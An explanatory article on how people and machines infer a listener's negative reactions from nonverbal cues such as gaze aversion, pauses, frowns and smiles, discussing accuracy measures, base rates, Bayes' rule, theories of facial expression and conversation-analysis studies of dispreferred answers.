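# Inferring a Conversation Partner's Negative Reactions from Nonverbal Cues, and How Reliable the Inference Is

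## What is inferred, from which cues, and how accuracy is measured

People in conversation keep track of how others react to what they say, and much of their evidence is nonverbal, such as a frown, a glance away or a late answer. A negative reaction is an unfavourable inner response to what someone has just said, including discomfort, disagreement, confusion, annoyance or boredom, whether or not it shows. A cue is an observable behaviour from which another person or a machine infers that reaction. Psychologists, engineers and conversation analysts (who examine recordings of talk in detail) study this inference. Some developers also use the results to train AI systems.

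Suppose one colleague asks another to cover the Saturday shift. The second colleague looks toward the window, pauses for a second, and says "sure". The first colleague may well conclude that the request was unwelcome.

The colleague's look away and silence may have been a negative reaction, but people also look away to think. *Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy in autism spectrum disorder* describes this as ordinary behaviour during demanding mental work, common while a person thinks and rare while the same person listens. The colleague may be going through Saturday's plans. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of conversation in the Australian language Garrwa, collects several causes of silence before an answer from earlier work: a search for a word, trouble hearing, puzzlement about what the speaker is offering, missing knowledge, and disagreement. The colleague might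 also have been distracted by a half-written email, or by a lorry braking in the street just as the question ended.

Shyness may also reduce eye contact. *More than a face*, a review of social anxiety, reports that independent observers judged people with social anxiety disorder to make less eye contact than others. The link may not extend to everyone who dislikes being looked at. In *No evidence that gaze anxiety predicts gaze avoidance behavior*, Tönsing, Schiller and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 51 people with high or low self-reported gaze anxiety as each talked to a stranger. Gaze anxiety did not predict who looked away.

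These explanations can also be true together. The colleague may be thinking, and thinking about how to get out of it.

### Reaction, display and reading

The everyday phrase "she reacted badly" combines a reaction, a display and a reading. The reaction is internal. The display is whatever the face, eyes, voice and body do that someone else could observe. The reading is the conclusion an observer draws from the display. The inference can go wrong because the display doesn't match the reaction or because the observer misreads the display.

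When observers misjudge a reaction, they have usually mistaken its cause. The colleague may be annoyed and look annoyed, and the observer may recognize this correctly. But if the annoyance is about the lorry, an observer who attributes it to the request is wrong about how the request was received.

Expressions can mislead because people hide what they feel and also feign what they don't feel. The psychologist Klaus Scherer distinguishes "push" effects, in which internal changes produce an expression, from "pull" effects, in which external demands such as good manners shape it into something acceptable. When someone smiles politely to hide an objection, the smile is mostly a pull effect.

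The inference fails when the signal is degraded, as on a bad video call, or when the observer relies on an uninformative cue. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* cites an experiment by Hess and Kleck in which judges relied on an uninformative cue. They watched videos of spontaneous and posed expressions and were asked what had guided their impressions. The judges named wrinkling at the corners of the eyes as an important sign of spontaneity, but in those videos it did not distinguish spontaneous expressions from posed ones.

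*Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer, 2015) formalises this chain by extending the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which an observer infers something hidden from several uncertain cues. In the extended model, a person expresses an inner state in measurable cues, the observer forms impressions of those cues, and the observer then uses the impressions to infer the state. The statistics for the simpler lens model measure how well the cues track the inner state, how well the same cues account for the observer's judgments, and how closely the two patterns match. If nothing outside the measured cues links state and judgment, accuracy (the correlation between the two) is the product of those three numbers. With invented values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, accuracy is about 0.34, lower than any of them. A very consistent observer can therefore still be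 inaccurate if the cues carry little information about the state or the observer gives weight to the wrong ones.

Bänziger and colleagues applied their models to 304 recordings of professional actors speaking nonsense sentences. The "inner state" was the emotion each actor set out to enact, which is much more clearly defined than a colleague's opinion of working on Saturday.

### Four families of cue

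Facial cues include a lowered brow, a wince and a tightened mouth. People also lower their brows when they concentrate, and theorists disagree about how closely any facial expression corresponds to an emotion.

Gaze cues concern where the listener looks and for how long, above all whether the eyes leave the speaker and when they come back.

The voice and timing cues are a gap before an answer, fillers such as "um" and "well", and slow or flat delivery. In an example from *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, a telephone caller asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, gets about two seconds of silence, and answers his own question with "Probably not."

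Disengagement is withdrawal from the conversation. The listener turns away or adopts a closed posture, replies more briefly and vaguely, or stops giving backchannels, the nods and "mm-hm"s that show someone is following.

Everyday advice mixes cues from different families. Truman State University's conversation guide *Discomfort* lists a diverted gaze, a quick grimace, crossed arms and a longer-than-usual pause as signs of discomfort. It adds that a pause may only mean the person needs time to think, in which case they will usually say so soon.

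### What a reading can be scored against

To measure how often readings are right, researchers need a standard to compare them with. This standard is usually called ground truth, though none of the available standards is reliable enough to justify the name.

The obvious way to check an inference is against the listener's self-report, since nobody else has direct access to the reaction. Self-report shows only what the listener is able and willing to say about it. Park, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations*, caution that people conceal emotions, are not always aware of them, and sometimes cannot put them into words. They even suggest that emotions may have no ground truth.

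It also matters when researchers ask people what they felt, because asking during a conversation disturbs it and asking afterward relies on memory. Park and colleagues asked afterward. They had 32 students debate in pairs for about ten minutes, then had each student watch the video and rate their own and their partner's emotions for every five seconds of it. Five outsiders rated the same footage. The researchers acknowledged that seeing their own faces could lead participants to judge themselves as an observer would, and they told participants to report what they had felt, not what they saw. Agreement was low in general. For 22 of the 32 participants, self-ratings of arousal (how worked up the person felt) matched the outsiders' ratings better than the debate partner's. This is surprising, but the comparison favours the outsiders because the researchers combined their five ratings by majority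 vote, which reduces the effect of individual errors, while each partner rated alone.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) measured how well outside ratings of speakers' emotions agreed with the speakers' own ratings in two collections of recorded speech, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In the first collection, speakers rated themselves straight after each monologue. Agreement was only 0.30 on how pleasant or unpleasant the speaker felt, and there was none on how calm or excited the speaker felt. In the second, speakers rated themselves after re-watching their recordings, and agreement was 0.78 and 0.56 respectively. The researchers think the timing of the self-reports is the likely reason for the difference. It may be, but the second collection also consists of acted conversations, and actors try to make their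 emotions easy to read.

Having users press a button during the conversation shortens the delay. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, had 40 people hold six conversations each with a talking robot whose script included interruptions, irrelevant comments, and too much or too little information. After replying to each robot utterance, users pressed a button to say whether it had been a mistake or inappropriate. The press shows that the user noticed a problem, and in which exchange, but not how the user felt about it, since a person can mark an irrelevant remark as a mistake and find it funny. People who can report a problem with a button also have less need to frown, and Janssens and colleagues ask whether having the button affected how much users showed their reactions.

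In an experimental manipulation, the researcher does something that ought to produce a reaction in the listener, such as planting an error, and compares the listener's behaviour afterwards with moments when nothing was planted. If the researcher plants errors at random and frowns become more common after them, the errors caused the frowns. The method cannot show that a particular listener minded an error, or even noticed it. Janssens and colleagues criticise earlier robot studies for relying on planted failures without checking whether users noticed or minded them, and cite a case in which some users did not perceive the robot's intended breach of social norms as a breach.

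Outside raters are the cheapest option, and many datasets depend on them. They establish how a display looks to other people, which may not match what the person feels, and the available comparisons are not encouraging. In customer-service conversations, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found that agreement between customers' and outsiders' emotion labels was about 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the annoyance that customers reported looked neutral to the outsiders. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Human annotators and language models then labelled the same posts, and their chance-corrected agreement with the users ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Posts lack facial and vocal cues, so the size of that gap may not carry over to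 live conversation.

Agreement among raters does not show that they are accurate, because observers who share a mistaken rule will agree and still be wrong. Earlier studies that El-Tawil and colleagues cite found that observers agree with one another more than they agree with the speaker. The best-documented example of a shared mistaken rule comes from research on lying. *Strong, but Wrong* (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) describes a survey of 2,320 people in 58 countries about how to spot a liar. The most common answer, given by 64% of them, was that liars look away, but research on actual lies does not support this.

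No single standard, then, can establish whether an inference is accurate. For judgments of personality, the psychologist David Funder advises collecting as many criteria as possible. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* adopts this advice, and it applies here too. One of Funder's criteria is whether a judgment predicts what the person later does. In the Saturday case, that would mean seeing whether the colleague turns up or starts looking for a swap.

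### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Once a standard exists, even an imperfect one, scoring only requires counting. In a hypothetical example, one listener receives 100 requests and reacts negatively to 20 of them.

| | Listener looks away | Listener does not look away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reaction | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No negative reaction | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

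The base rate is how often negative reactions occur overall, here 20%. The hit rate is the share of real negative reactions that the cue flags (12 of 20, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of other moments that the cue wrongly flags (16 of 80, or 20%). Medical writers call the hit rate sensitivity and report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

The person asking about Saturday has seen the look away and wants to know how likely it is that the other person took the request badly. That probability is the predictive value, 12 of the 28 looks away, or 43%, and none of the numbers above measures it. Habibzadeh (2025) remarks in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* that doctors commonly mistake the chance of a positive test in a sick patient for the chance of sickness in a patient who tests positive.

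Percentage correct is a poor measure when negative reactions are rare. In the invented table, treating every look away as a bad sign, and everything else as fine, is right 76 times in 100, but always assuming that things went well is right 80 times. In the robot experiment, users flagged 27.2% of about 2,600 exchanges, so a detector that never reported a problem would have been right 73% of the time while missing every flagged exchange.

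The opposite strategy, flagging every request, guarantees a hit rate of 100%. *Shades of smiles* corrects for this with the psychologist Hugh Wagner's "unbiased hit rate", which is the hit rate multiplied by the predictive value. Looking away, used as a cue, scores 0.60 × 0.43, or about 0.26, while flagging all 100 requests scores 1.00 × 0.20, or 0.20.

Many cues, such as the length of a pause, come in degrees, so someone has to choose a threshold for what counts as a sign of a negative reaction. Lowering the threshold catches more negative reactions but also raises more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen negative reaction than to a randomly chosen moment without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the simulations of *Area under the ROC Curve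 has the most consistent evaluation*, AUC changed little as the base rate changed, while predictive values varied widely. This makes AUC useful for comparing detectors across datasets, but a detector with a respectable AUC can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm when negative reactions are rare.

Errors in the reference standard distort all these scores. Habibzadeh gives the example of a test with a true hit rate of 95% and a true false-alarm rate of 20%. Scored against a reference that misses 15% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the test appears to have a hit rate of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. The calculation assumes that the test and the reference make unrelated mistakes. When they make the same mistakes, the test can instead look better than it is, as happens when a detector has learned its raters' most common misreading.

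### Bayes' rule

The predictive value of 43% holds only where a fifth of requests go down badly. Bayes' rule moves the result to other settings, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 1/4. The rule is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds of 1/4 come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which for looking away is 60% / 20% = 3. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 3/4, which is a probability of 3/7, the same 43%.

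If the same listener, with the same habits, is in a tense meeting where half of all requests are received badly, the prior odds of a negative reaction are 1. A look away raises the odds to 3, a probability of 75%. Among close friends, where one request in twenty is received badly, the prior odds are 1/19 and the probability after a look away is about 14%. The cue multiplies the odds by 3 in all three settings, so the probabilities differ only because the prior odds do.

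A missing cue is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the share of negative reactions without the cue divided by the share of other moments without it, here 40% / 80%, or 1/2. In the original setting, a steady gaze lowers the chance of a negative reaction only modestly, from 20% to 11% (odds of 1/4 to 1/8).

The prior can take the situation into account instead of being a simple average. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* discusses a model in which observers assume that situations cause emotions and emotions cause expressions, so they use both the situation and the face to estimate the emotion. Someone who knows that the colleague has worked three Saturdays in a row should start with higher odds of a negative reaction than someone who doesn't.

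Hit and false-alarm rates can differ between settings more than the example assumes. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 medical studies in which false alarms became more frequent where the condition was more common. Also, likelihood ratios from several cues can be multiplied only if the cues are independent given the reaction. Looking away and pausing are not, because a person who stops to think will often do both. Counting the colleague's glance and silence as separate evidence would therefore overstate the case for reluctance.

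## Reading the face

Suppose the colleague asked to work on Saturday had frowned instead of looking away. Many people would take the frown as an answer because they believe particular facial expressions reveal particular emotions. Psychologists have tested this belief for decades and still disagree about what a frown is and how much anyone can learn from it.

### Three theories of facial expression

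Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman did most to establish, holds that emotions such as anger, disgust and fear evolved with their own facial signals. In anger, according to Ekman, the brows come down and together, the upper eyelids rise and the lips tighten. In 1980 he wrote that people anywhere in the world who feel the same emotion and don't try to disguise it show the same facial expression. James Russell, a critic of the theory, quotes the passage in *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), a written exchange between supporters of rival theories.

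Recent supporters claim less than Ekman did. In the same exchange, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro describe emotional signals as patterns that unfold over time and involve the voice, gaze, head and body as well as the face. They think that some emotions, such as gratitude, have no distinct facial expression, but that anger and disgust have characteristic facial movements, which vary with the person and the context. Jessica Tracy, another supporter, and Azim Shariff suggest in a chart reproduced in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) that the disgust face serves to narrow the openings through which a person might inhale contaminants and to warn others about bad food and distasteful ideas.

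According to basic emotion theory, a listener who dislikes a remark tends to show the expression for the emotion they feel, such as lowered brows and tight lips for anger or a wrinkled nose for disgust. When the listener smiles or stays blank, supporters of the theory look for a reason the expected expression didn't appear. The feeling may have been too weak to show, or the listener may have followed a display rule, a social convention about which expressions are acceptable.

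In Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view, a facial display is a move in a negotiation with whoever is watching. A threatening face indicates that an attack may follow unless the other person changes course, though it doesn't commit anyone to attacking. A smile makes friendly contact more likely in some circumstances, whether or not the person smiling is happy. Fridlund leaves emotion out because he thinks an account of what displays do for people neither needs it nor gains from it. A listener who dislikes a proposal might frown to make the speaker back down or smile to avoid conflict. Fridlund doesn't think politeness covers a true expression underneath, so neither face would be more genuine than the other. Which one appears should depend on what the listener wants from the speaker.

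Constructionists, among them Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett, hold that a word like "anger" names a varied collection of episodes, not a mechanism that produces a standard face. Angry people may scowl, laugh or widen their eyes, depending on the situation. Russell looks for the causes of single movements, and suggests that frightened people's eyes may widen because they are searching for a way out. If so, wide eyes depend on whether a person is searching, not on whether that person is afraid. Constructionists therefore expect dislike to have no characteristic face. They expect a listener's face to depend on what the listener is doing in the conversation, so an observer who sees only the face should often be wrong.

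The theories differ most clearly over people who feel a strong emotion with nobody to show it to. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies that looked for the Duchenne smile in judo fighters who had just won a match. This smile raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and many psychologists have considered it a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in the first study, all of them while interacting with someone, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Engagement with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Fridlund would expect this result, which is hard to reconcile with Ekman's 1980 claim.

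A conversation always has an audience, however, and under all three theories a displeased listener may smile in front of one. Russell complains that supporters of basic emotion theory tend to bring in display rules only after the predicted face has failed to appear, which makes the theory impossible to disprove. People can make the same mistake in everyday life. If they interpret a frown as displeasure and a smile as hidden displeasure, they can't learn from the face whether the listener is displeased.

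### How often the face and the emotion go together

Barrett and colleagues asked whether people's faces match their emotions consistently enough for anyone to infer one from the other. They focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and did not set out to judge between the theories.

The review uses two measures, reliability and specificity. Reliability is how often the emotion produces the expression, for example how often angry people scowl. It is the same as the hit rate. Specificity is how rarely the expression occurs without the emotion, for example how rarely people scowl when they aren't angry. Neither measure is the predictive value, which is the probability that a scowling person is angry. The terms are easy to mix up. A diagram in the review defines "positive predictive value" as the probability that an angry person is scowling, which is reliability.

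In the review, reliability of 70% or more is strong support for the common belief, 40% to 69% is moderate, and 20% to 39% is weak. Scowling in anger falls in the weak range. Barrett put its reliability at about 25% in an article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2019), and added that people also scowl for other reasons, such as when they concentrate. Across the six emotions, the expected expression appeared in 22% of episodes on average, with a range from 11% to 35%. The specificity of these expressions is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often an expression appeared without its emotion.

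That gap matters a great deal when interpreting a scowl. In the previous section's invented example, 20 of 100 requests annoyed the listener. If annoyed listeners scowl a quarter of the time, that makes 5 scowls. If listeners also scowl at 5% of the other 80 requests, there are 4 more, and a scowl means annoyance 5 times in 9, or 56%. If they scowl at 20% of the others, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes, there are 16 more and the figure drops to 24%, barely above the base rate. The lack of a scowl is weak evidence in either case. Even at the 5% rate, it reduces the chance of annoyance only from 20% to about 16%.

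The largest dispute over the numbers concerns the meta-analyses in Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, which pool the results of many studies. They began with studies that had looked for complete expressions using the Facial Action Coding System, in which trained coders record each visible facial movement as a numbered action unit (lowering the brows is number 4). The average co-occurrence of emotion and expression was .13, and it rose to .23 when they included partial expressions and other coding methods. The average correlation between the intensity of the emotion people reported and the intensity of the predicted expression was .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial expressions.

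Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) replied in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* that the same numbers are large. They calculate that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76% of the results from earlier meta-analyses of social and personality research. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left out designs that compare the same person across occasions, and had kept studies of "amusement" out of their main analyses of happiness. Witkower and colleagues expect that a fuller set of studies would show an even stronger link.

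The two sides differ mainly over what to compare the numbers with. If faces had nothing to do with emotions, the correlation would be close to zero, so .30 is a respectable result for a theory which holds that they are connected. But an observer judging a single face needs a much higher correlation. If the correlation is .30 and both measures follow a bell curve, then of two people chosen at random, the one with the stronger expression also has the stronger emotion about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Keltner and Cordaro, who are on Tracy's side of the theoretical argument, put the typical correlations at .25 to .40 in the 2015 exchange and described them as weak.

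The objection about exclusions may matter more for conversation than the argument over adjectives. Someone talking to a colleague of five years compares the colleague's face with how it looked a minute earlier, not with a stranger's face. Studies that follow one person across occasions come closer to testing that comparison.

The six categories may also be too specific. Someone who wants to know whether a request went down badly doesn't need to tell anger from disgust. Barrett and colleagues recount an early study in which researchers gave babies a biscuit, took it away, and interpreted the resulting scowls as anger. Members of the same research programme later concluded that such movements, including lowered brows and pressed lips, went with unpleasantness and distress in general. Judging that "something is wrong" might therefore succeed more often than judging that someone is "angry", at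 least with babies, who can't yet disguise their expressions around others. The six categories also leave out some of what faces show. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, based on an analysis of 45,231 videos of people's reactions.

The textbook angry face is uncommon, but everybody knows it and people produce it when asked. In studies that Barrett and colleagues review, participants from several countries posed the face they believed they made when angry, and the poses matched the predicted expression much better than spontaneous faces do. The match is weaker when people are given a detailed situation to act out. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states in photographs*,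 analysed 604 pictures of actors who had each received a detailed scenario, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers used other people's ratings to sort the scenarios into 13 emotions. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. They did not reach that level for anger, although it was the largest group, with 128 scenarios. These were performances in still photographs, so they are not direct evidence about felt anger, but they do suggest that the standard scowl illustrates the word "anger" better than any particular angry situation.

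### Lowered brows

The frown is probably the listener's expression that speakers worry about most, but it is ambiguous even by the standards of basic emotion theory. A catalogue by Keltner, Tracy and others, reprinted by Barrett and colleagues, lists lowered brows in the expressions of anger, confusion, fear, pain and sadness. The confused face also has narrowed eyelids and a tilted head, while the angry face has wide eyes and tightened lips. An observer who notices only the brows cannot tell confusion from anger.

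Confusion is also a negative reaction, but a confused listener needs an explanation. A speaker who notices a problem but mistakes confusion for another negative reaction may apologise or drop the subject instead of explaining.

Hömke, Levinson and colleagues (2025), in *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction*, found that people in conversation often treat a frown as a request for information. They collected 586 moments in recorded Dutch conversations when a listener signalled trouble in words, such as "huh?", "who?" or "you mean John?". The listener's brows moved in 46% of these cases, going up about as often as down. Speakers' spoken replies included a clarification 56% of the time when the brows went down, 37% when the listener used words alone, and 30% when the brows went up. Listeners lowered their brows more often with questions like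 "who?", which ask for clarification anyway, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of question. Early brow movements did not lead to quicker replies, although the researchers had expected them to forewarn the speaker.

They also found 11 cases in which the listener frowned without speaking and the speaker clarified anyway. In one, a speaker mentioned having "it" on a phone, saw the listener frown, and added "what her name is". The sample is small, and the researchers recorded brow movements only where a repair followed or the listener had asked for one, so they cannot tell how many silent frowns speakers ignored or how many expressed annoyance.

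In a second study, Hömke and colleagues tested whether frowning at speakers causes them to give longer answers. Thirty-four people answered questions such as "How was your weekend, what did you do?" from a virtual character on a screen. A hidden assistant listened and pressed a button whenever a response from the character seemed natural. In one condition, every press made the character nod. In another, a computer program turned some of the presses into half-second frowns, and in a third it replaced those frowns with no response. People talked for several seconds longer when the character frowned. The program placed the frowns without regard to what anyone had said, so people were responding to confusion that did not exist. Hömke and colleagues note that they tested how speakers perceive a frown, not what the person frowning intends.

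### Smiles that cover something else

A smile is not a reliable sign that a conversation is going well. Embarrassed people, for example, also smile. In the 2015 exchange, Keltner and Cordaro describe the display of embarrassment as a controlled smile with a lowered head and averted gaze. They stress that the smile alone doesn't signal the emotion, so an observer who looks only at the mouth will miss the embarrassment.

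People also smile when frustrated, apparently without knowing it. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) first asked 15 office workers to describe a frustrating experience to a computer character and show their frustration. The participants did not smile in 90% of these acted cases.

The researchers then genuinely frustrated 27 other people. They asked each one to fill in a web form and told them, falsely, that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished it in under two minutes. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen. The form rejected the date for being in the wrong format, though it had never specified one, and then rejected the personal description for being under 500 characters. It then showed a series of nearly illegible CAPTCHAs and marked every answer wrong. Finally, it asked participants to look into the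 camera and explain why they, unlike most people, had been too slow. The participants reported considerable frustration, and in 90% of cases they smiled.

People who watched the recordings could not tell what the smiles meant either. They mistook most of the frustrated smiles for delight, doing worse than chance. A computer program that analysed how the smiles developed over time distinguished frustrated smiles from smiles at a funny video with 92% accuracy, so the smiles did contain usable information. But the program only had to choose between two known situations, and every participant had experienced them in the same order.

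It is less clear why participants smiled. Hoque and colleagues wonder whether people stay socially aware even with a machine, which would fit Fridlund's theory. A supporter of Ekman could say the smiles masked frustration. Some participants may have found the form absurd and been both amused and frustrated. In a pilot, many people felt so awkward when they first faced the camera that they laughed with embarrassment or gave very short answers, so the researchers added a second warm-up question.

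These results are also a reason to distrust acted examples of negative reactions. Someone who learned to recognize frustration from the office workers would have looked for an unsmiling face and missed nearly everyone who struggled with the form.

### Which faces make people expect a "no"

Emmendorfer and Holler (2025), in *Facial signals shape predictions about the nature of upcoming conversational responses*, measured how observers interpret single facial movements. Eighty people completed the online experiment, and the analysis covers 77 of them, all native Dutch speakers. Participants watched two virtual women talk, seen from just behind one woman's shoulder. Each short dialogue ended with a proposal, offer, invitation or request. In one, a woman who cannot find her lecture notes hears her friend ask, "Do you want to copy mine?" The woman being asked then made one of eight facial signals,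 and the video stopped before she spoke. Participants rated the answer they expected from 1 ("definitely yes") to 6 ("definitely no").

| Signal before the answer | Average expected answer (1 = definitely yes, 6 = definitely no) |
|---|---|
| Smile | 1.20 |
| Dimpler (a tightened corner of the mouth) | 2.22 |
| Raised brows | 2.90 |
| Straight gaze, no other signal | 3.08 |
| Squint | 3.50 |
| Looking down | 3.91 |
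| Lowered brows | 4.34 |
| Wrinkled nose | 5.29 |

When the face was neutral and the gaze straight, viewers leaned slightly toward "yes". A wrinkled nose moved them furthest toward "no", much further than lowered brows or an averted gaze did. Ratings of the squint were almost evenly split, with 51% on the "yes" side. Emmendorfer and Holler think viewers may have taken the squint as a sign of thinking.

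Viewers who saw the dimpler expected a "yes", perhaps because the movement looks like half a smile when nothing else on the face changes. The researchers had predicted a "no", because earlier work had linked the dimpler to contempt and to the "not-face", a combination of movements that accompanies negation and moral disapproval. Lowered brows or a wrinkled nose might also give a different impression in combination with other movements, and real faces seldom move one part at a time. The last image stayed frozen for a second before the rating scale appeared, which made each signal harder to miss than it would be in ordinary conversation.

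The experiment measures what viewers expect but cannot show whether they are right, because the virtual woman never answers and has no opinion about the lecture notes. Testing whether a wrinkled nose precedes refusals would require recording real people, coding their facial expressions, and counting the replies that followed each expression.

Some of the expectations may be wrong. Viewers trusted the smile most, taking it to mean "definitely yes", but nearly all of Hoque's participants smiled while failing to complete a web form. The speakers in Hömke and colleagues' recordings often responded to a frown as if the listener needed to know more first. The viewers' rating scale ran from "yes" to "no" and had no option for this, so a viewer who saw puzzlement could only report it as a mild "no".

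Predicting a person's answer is also different from identifying their reaction, because people can turn down invitations they are delighted to receive and agree to requests they resent. The colleague who agreed to work on Saturday said "sure", so a viewer who had predicted "yes" from their face would have been correct but still would not know whether the colleague welcomed the request.

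## Reading gaze and pauses before an answer

The colleague looked toward the window and stayed silent for about a second before saying "sure" to the Saturday shift. Conversation analysts have studied such looks and silences for decades, largely because they often come before refusals. They have learned a fair amount about which answer is likely to follow, but much less about how the person answering feels.

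### Answers that questions are built to get

Invitations, requests and offers are designed to get a yes. Conversation analysts call the answer that a question is designed to get the "preferred response". An answer that goes against it, such as a refusal, is a "dispreferred response". They call this pattern "preference organisation".

People tend to deliver the two kinds of answer differently. *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) illustrates this with two invitations from one phone call. When Rose suggests that Bea come and see her sometimes, Bea says she would like to, starting before Rose has finished. When Rose invites her for coffee that same morning, Bea declines without saying "no". She makes a breathy noise, says "well", calls the offer awfully sweet, doubts that she can make it, and explains that she is running an ad in the paper and has to stay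 near the phone.

Preference in this sense doesn't depend on what anyone wants. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) gives the example of someone who feels obliged to offer the last of their chocolates. Acceptance is still the preferred response, even though the person offering hopes the other will decline.

The wording of a question also sets a preference, even when the question is about a plain fact. "Did you get it here?" favors a yes, while the "ever" in "Were you ever homesick?" favors a no. Answering "yes, terribly" to the second question is therefore a dispreferred response.

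The usual explanation for Bea's padding is that a refusal strains the relationship a little, and that delay, thanks and excuses reduce the strain. Delay also gives the person asking a chance to change the question. In an exchange that conversation analysts often cite, one speaker asks whether a place has a good cook, hears nothing for 1.7 seconds, and then asks, "Nothing special?" The other speaker can now agree by saying "No."

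Looking away may soften a refusal in a similar way. Kendrick and Holler (2017), in *Gaze Direction Signals Response Preference in Conversation*, suggest that people avoid refusing with a steady gaze because it comes across as blunt, though they call this idea speculative. In their recordings, seven of the only 11 dispreferred answers given with a steady gaze contained an outright "no", compared with fewer than a third of those given while looking away. They also offer a simpler explanation, that people normally look back at whoever has just asked them a question, so looking away at that moment is noticeable and makes the asker wonder why.

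### How much a look away predicts

Kendrick and Holler recorded seven conversations of about 20 minutes, each among three friends or acquaintances who wore eye-tracking glasses. For 184 answers to yes/no questions, they coded whether the person answering kept looking at the asker or looked away during the question, the pause after it or the answer.

| | Gaze averted | Gaze maintained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
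| Dispreferred answer | 50 | 11 | 61 |
| Preferred answer | 49 | 74 | 123 |
| Total | 99 | 85 | 184 |

An averted gaze accompanied a dispreferred answer in 50 of 99 cases (51%), and a maintained gaze did in 11 of 85 (13%). Regardless of gaze, 33% of answers were dispreferred.

The likelihood ratio for an averted gaze is 82% divided by 40%, or about 2.1. If only 10% of answers are dispreferred, the prior odds are 1/9, and multiplying them by 2.1 gives a probability of about 19%. Someone who took every averted gaze as a sign of a coming "no" would therefore be wrong about four times in five. A steady gaze is somewhat stronger evidence against a dispreferred answer, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 3%.

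These counts include people who looked away halfway through an answer, after the asker had already heard the important part. Kendrick and Holler therefore also checked where people were looking in the first 82 milliseconds of the answer, which is two frames of video. People were already looking away in 46 of the 61 dispreferred answers and 32 of the 123 preferred ones. This raises the likelihood ratio to 2.9, so a 10% chance of a dispreferred answer becomes 24%.

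Exactly when the person looks away doesn't seem to help predict their answer. Kendrick and Holler had predicted that people would look away earlier before a dispreferred answer, but they most often began about a tenth of a second after the question first sounded complete, whichever answer followed.

Askers sometimes revise a question when the other person looks away. In one recording, Ann asks Catherine, an Englishwoman who once lived in a conservative part of the Netherlands, whether she felt at home among the people there. As the question nears its end, Catherine looks away and starts rubbing her lip. Ann stretches the word "people" to more than a second, then asks something easier, whether Catherine could find a way of feeling at home. "Not really", Catherine says quietly. Kendrick and Holler found only six cases in which the asker revised a question like this, and in all of them the look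 away came with some other sign of trouble, such as an in-breath, so the cases can't show that anyone was reacting to gaze alone. However, adding in-breaths and the length of the gap to a statistical model that already included gaze did not significantly improve its prediction of the answer.

The cue depends on the person having first looked at the asker. Kendrick and Holler left out 15 answers because the person answering never looked at the asker during the question. They also note that people sitting side by side may just look ahead as they answer. These figures don't apply if the colleague was already gazing out of the window when the question about Saturday began.

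### A difficult answer or an unwelcome question

People may look away because their answer is complicated. Auer and Zima (2026), in *Does gaze aversion index dispreference or complexity of upcoming answers to questions?*, repeated the gaze analysis on a large collection of English and German conversations and found the same pattern for yes/no questions. The tendency to look away was even stronger for "what" and "why" questions, where an answer can't go against an expected yes or no.

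Auer and Zima then tested other definitions of preference. One of them, pragmatic preference, was associated with looking away. But in their regression analysis, no type of preference was a significant predictor. The significant predictors were hesitations, the length of the answer and the number of units it contained (a unit being roughly a word, phrase or clause that could stand as a complete turn). They conclude that looking away is mainly a sign that a complex answer is coming.

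Kendrick and Holler had considered whether answer length explained the link between looking away and dispreferred answers. Dispreferred answers in their data lasted 1.7 seconds on average and preferred ones 1.25, so they put preference and length into the same model. Both had an effect, but allowing for length hardly reduced the estimated effect of preference, from 2.27 to 2.16 on the model's log-odds scale. Even among answers of a single unit, people looked away more often when the answer was dispreferred.

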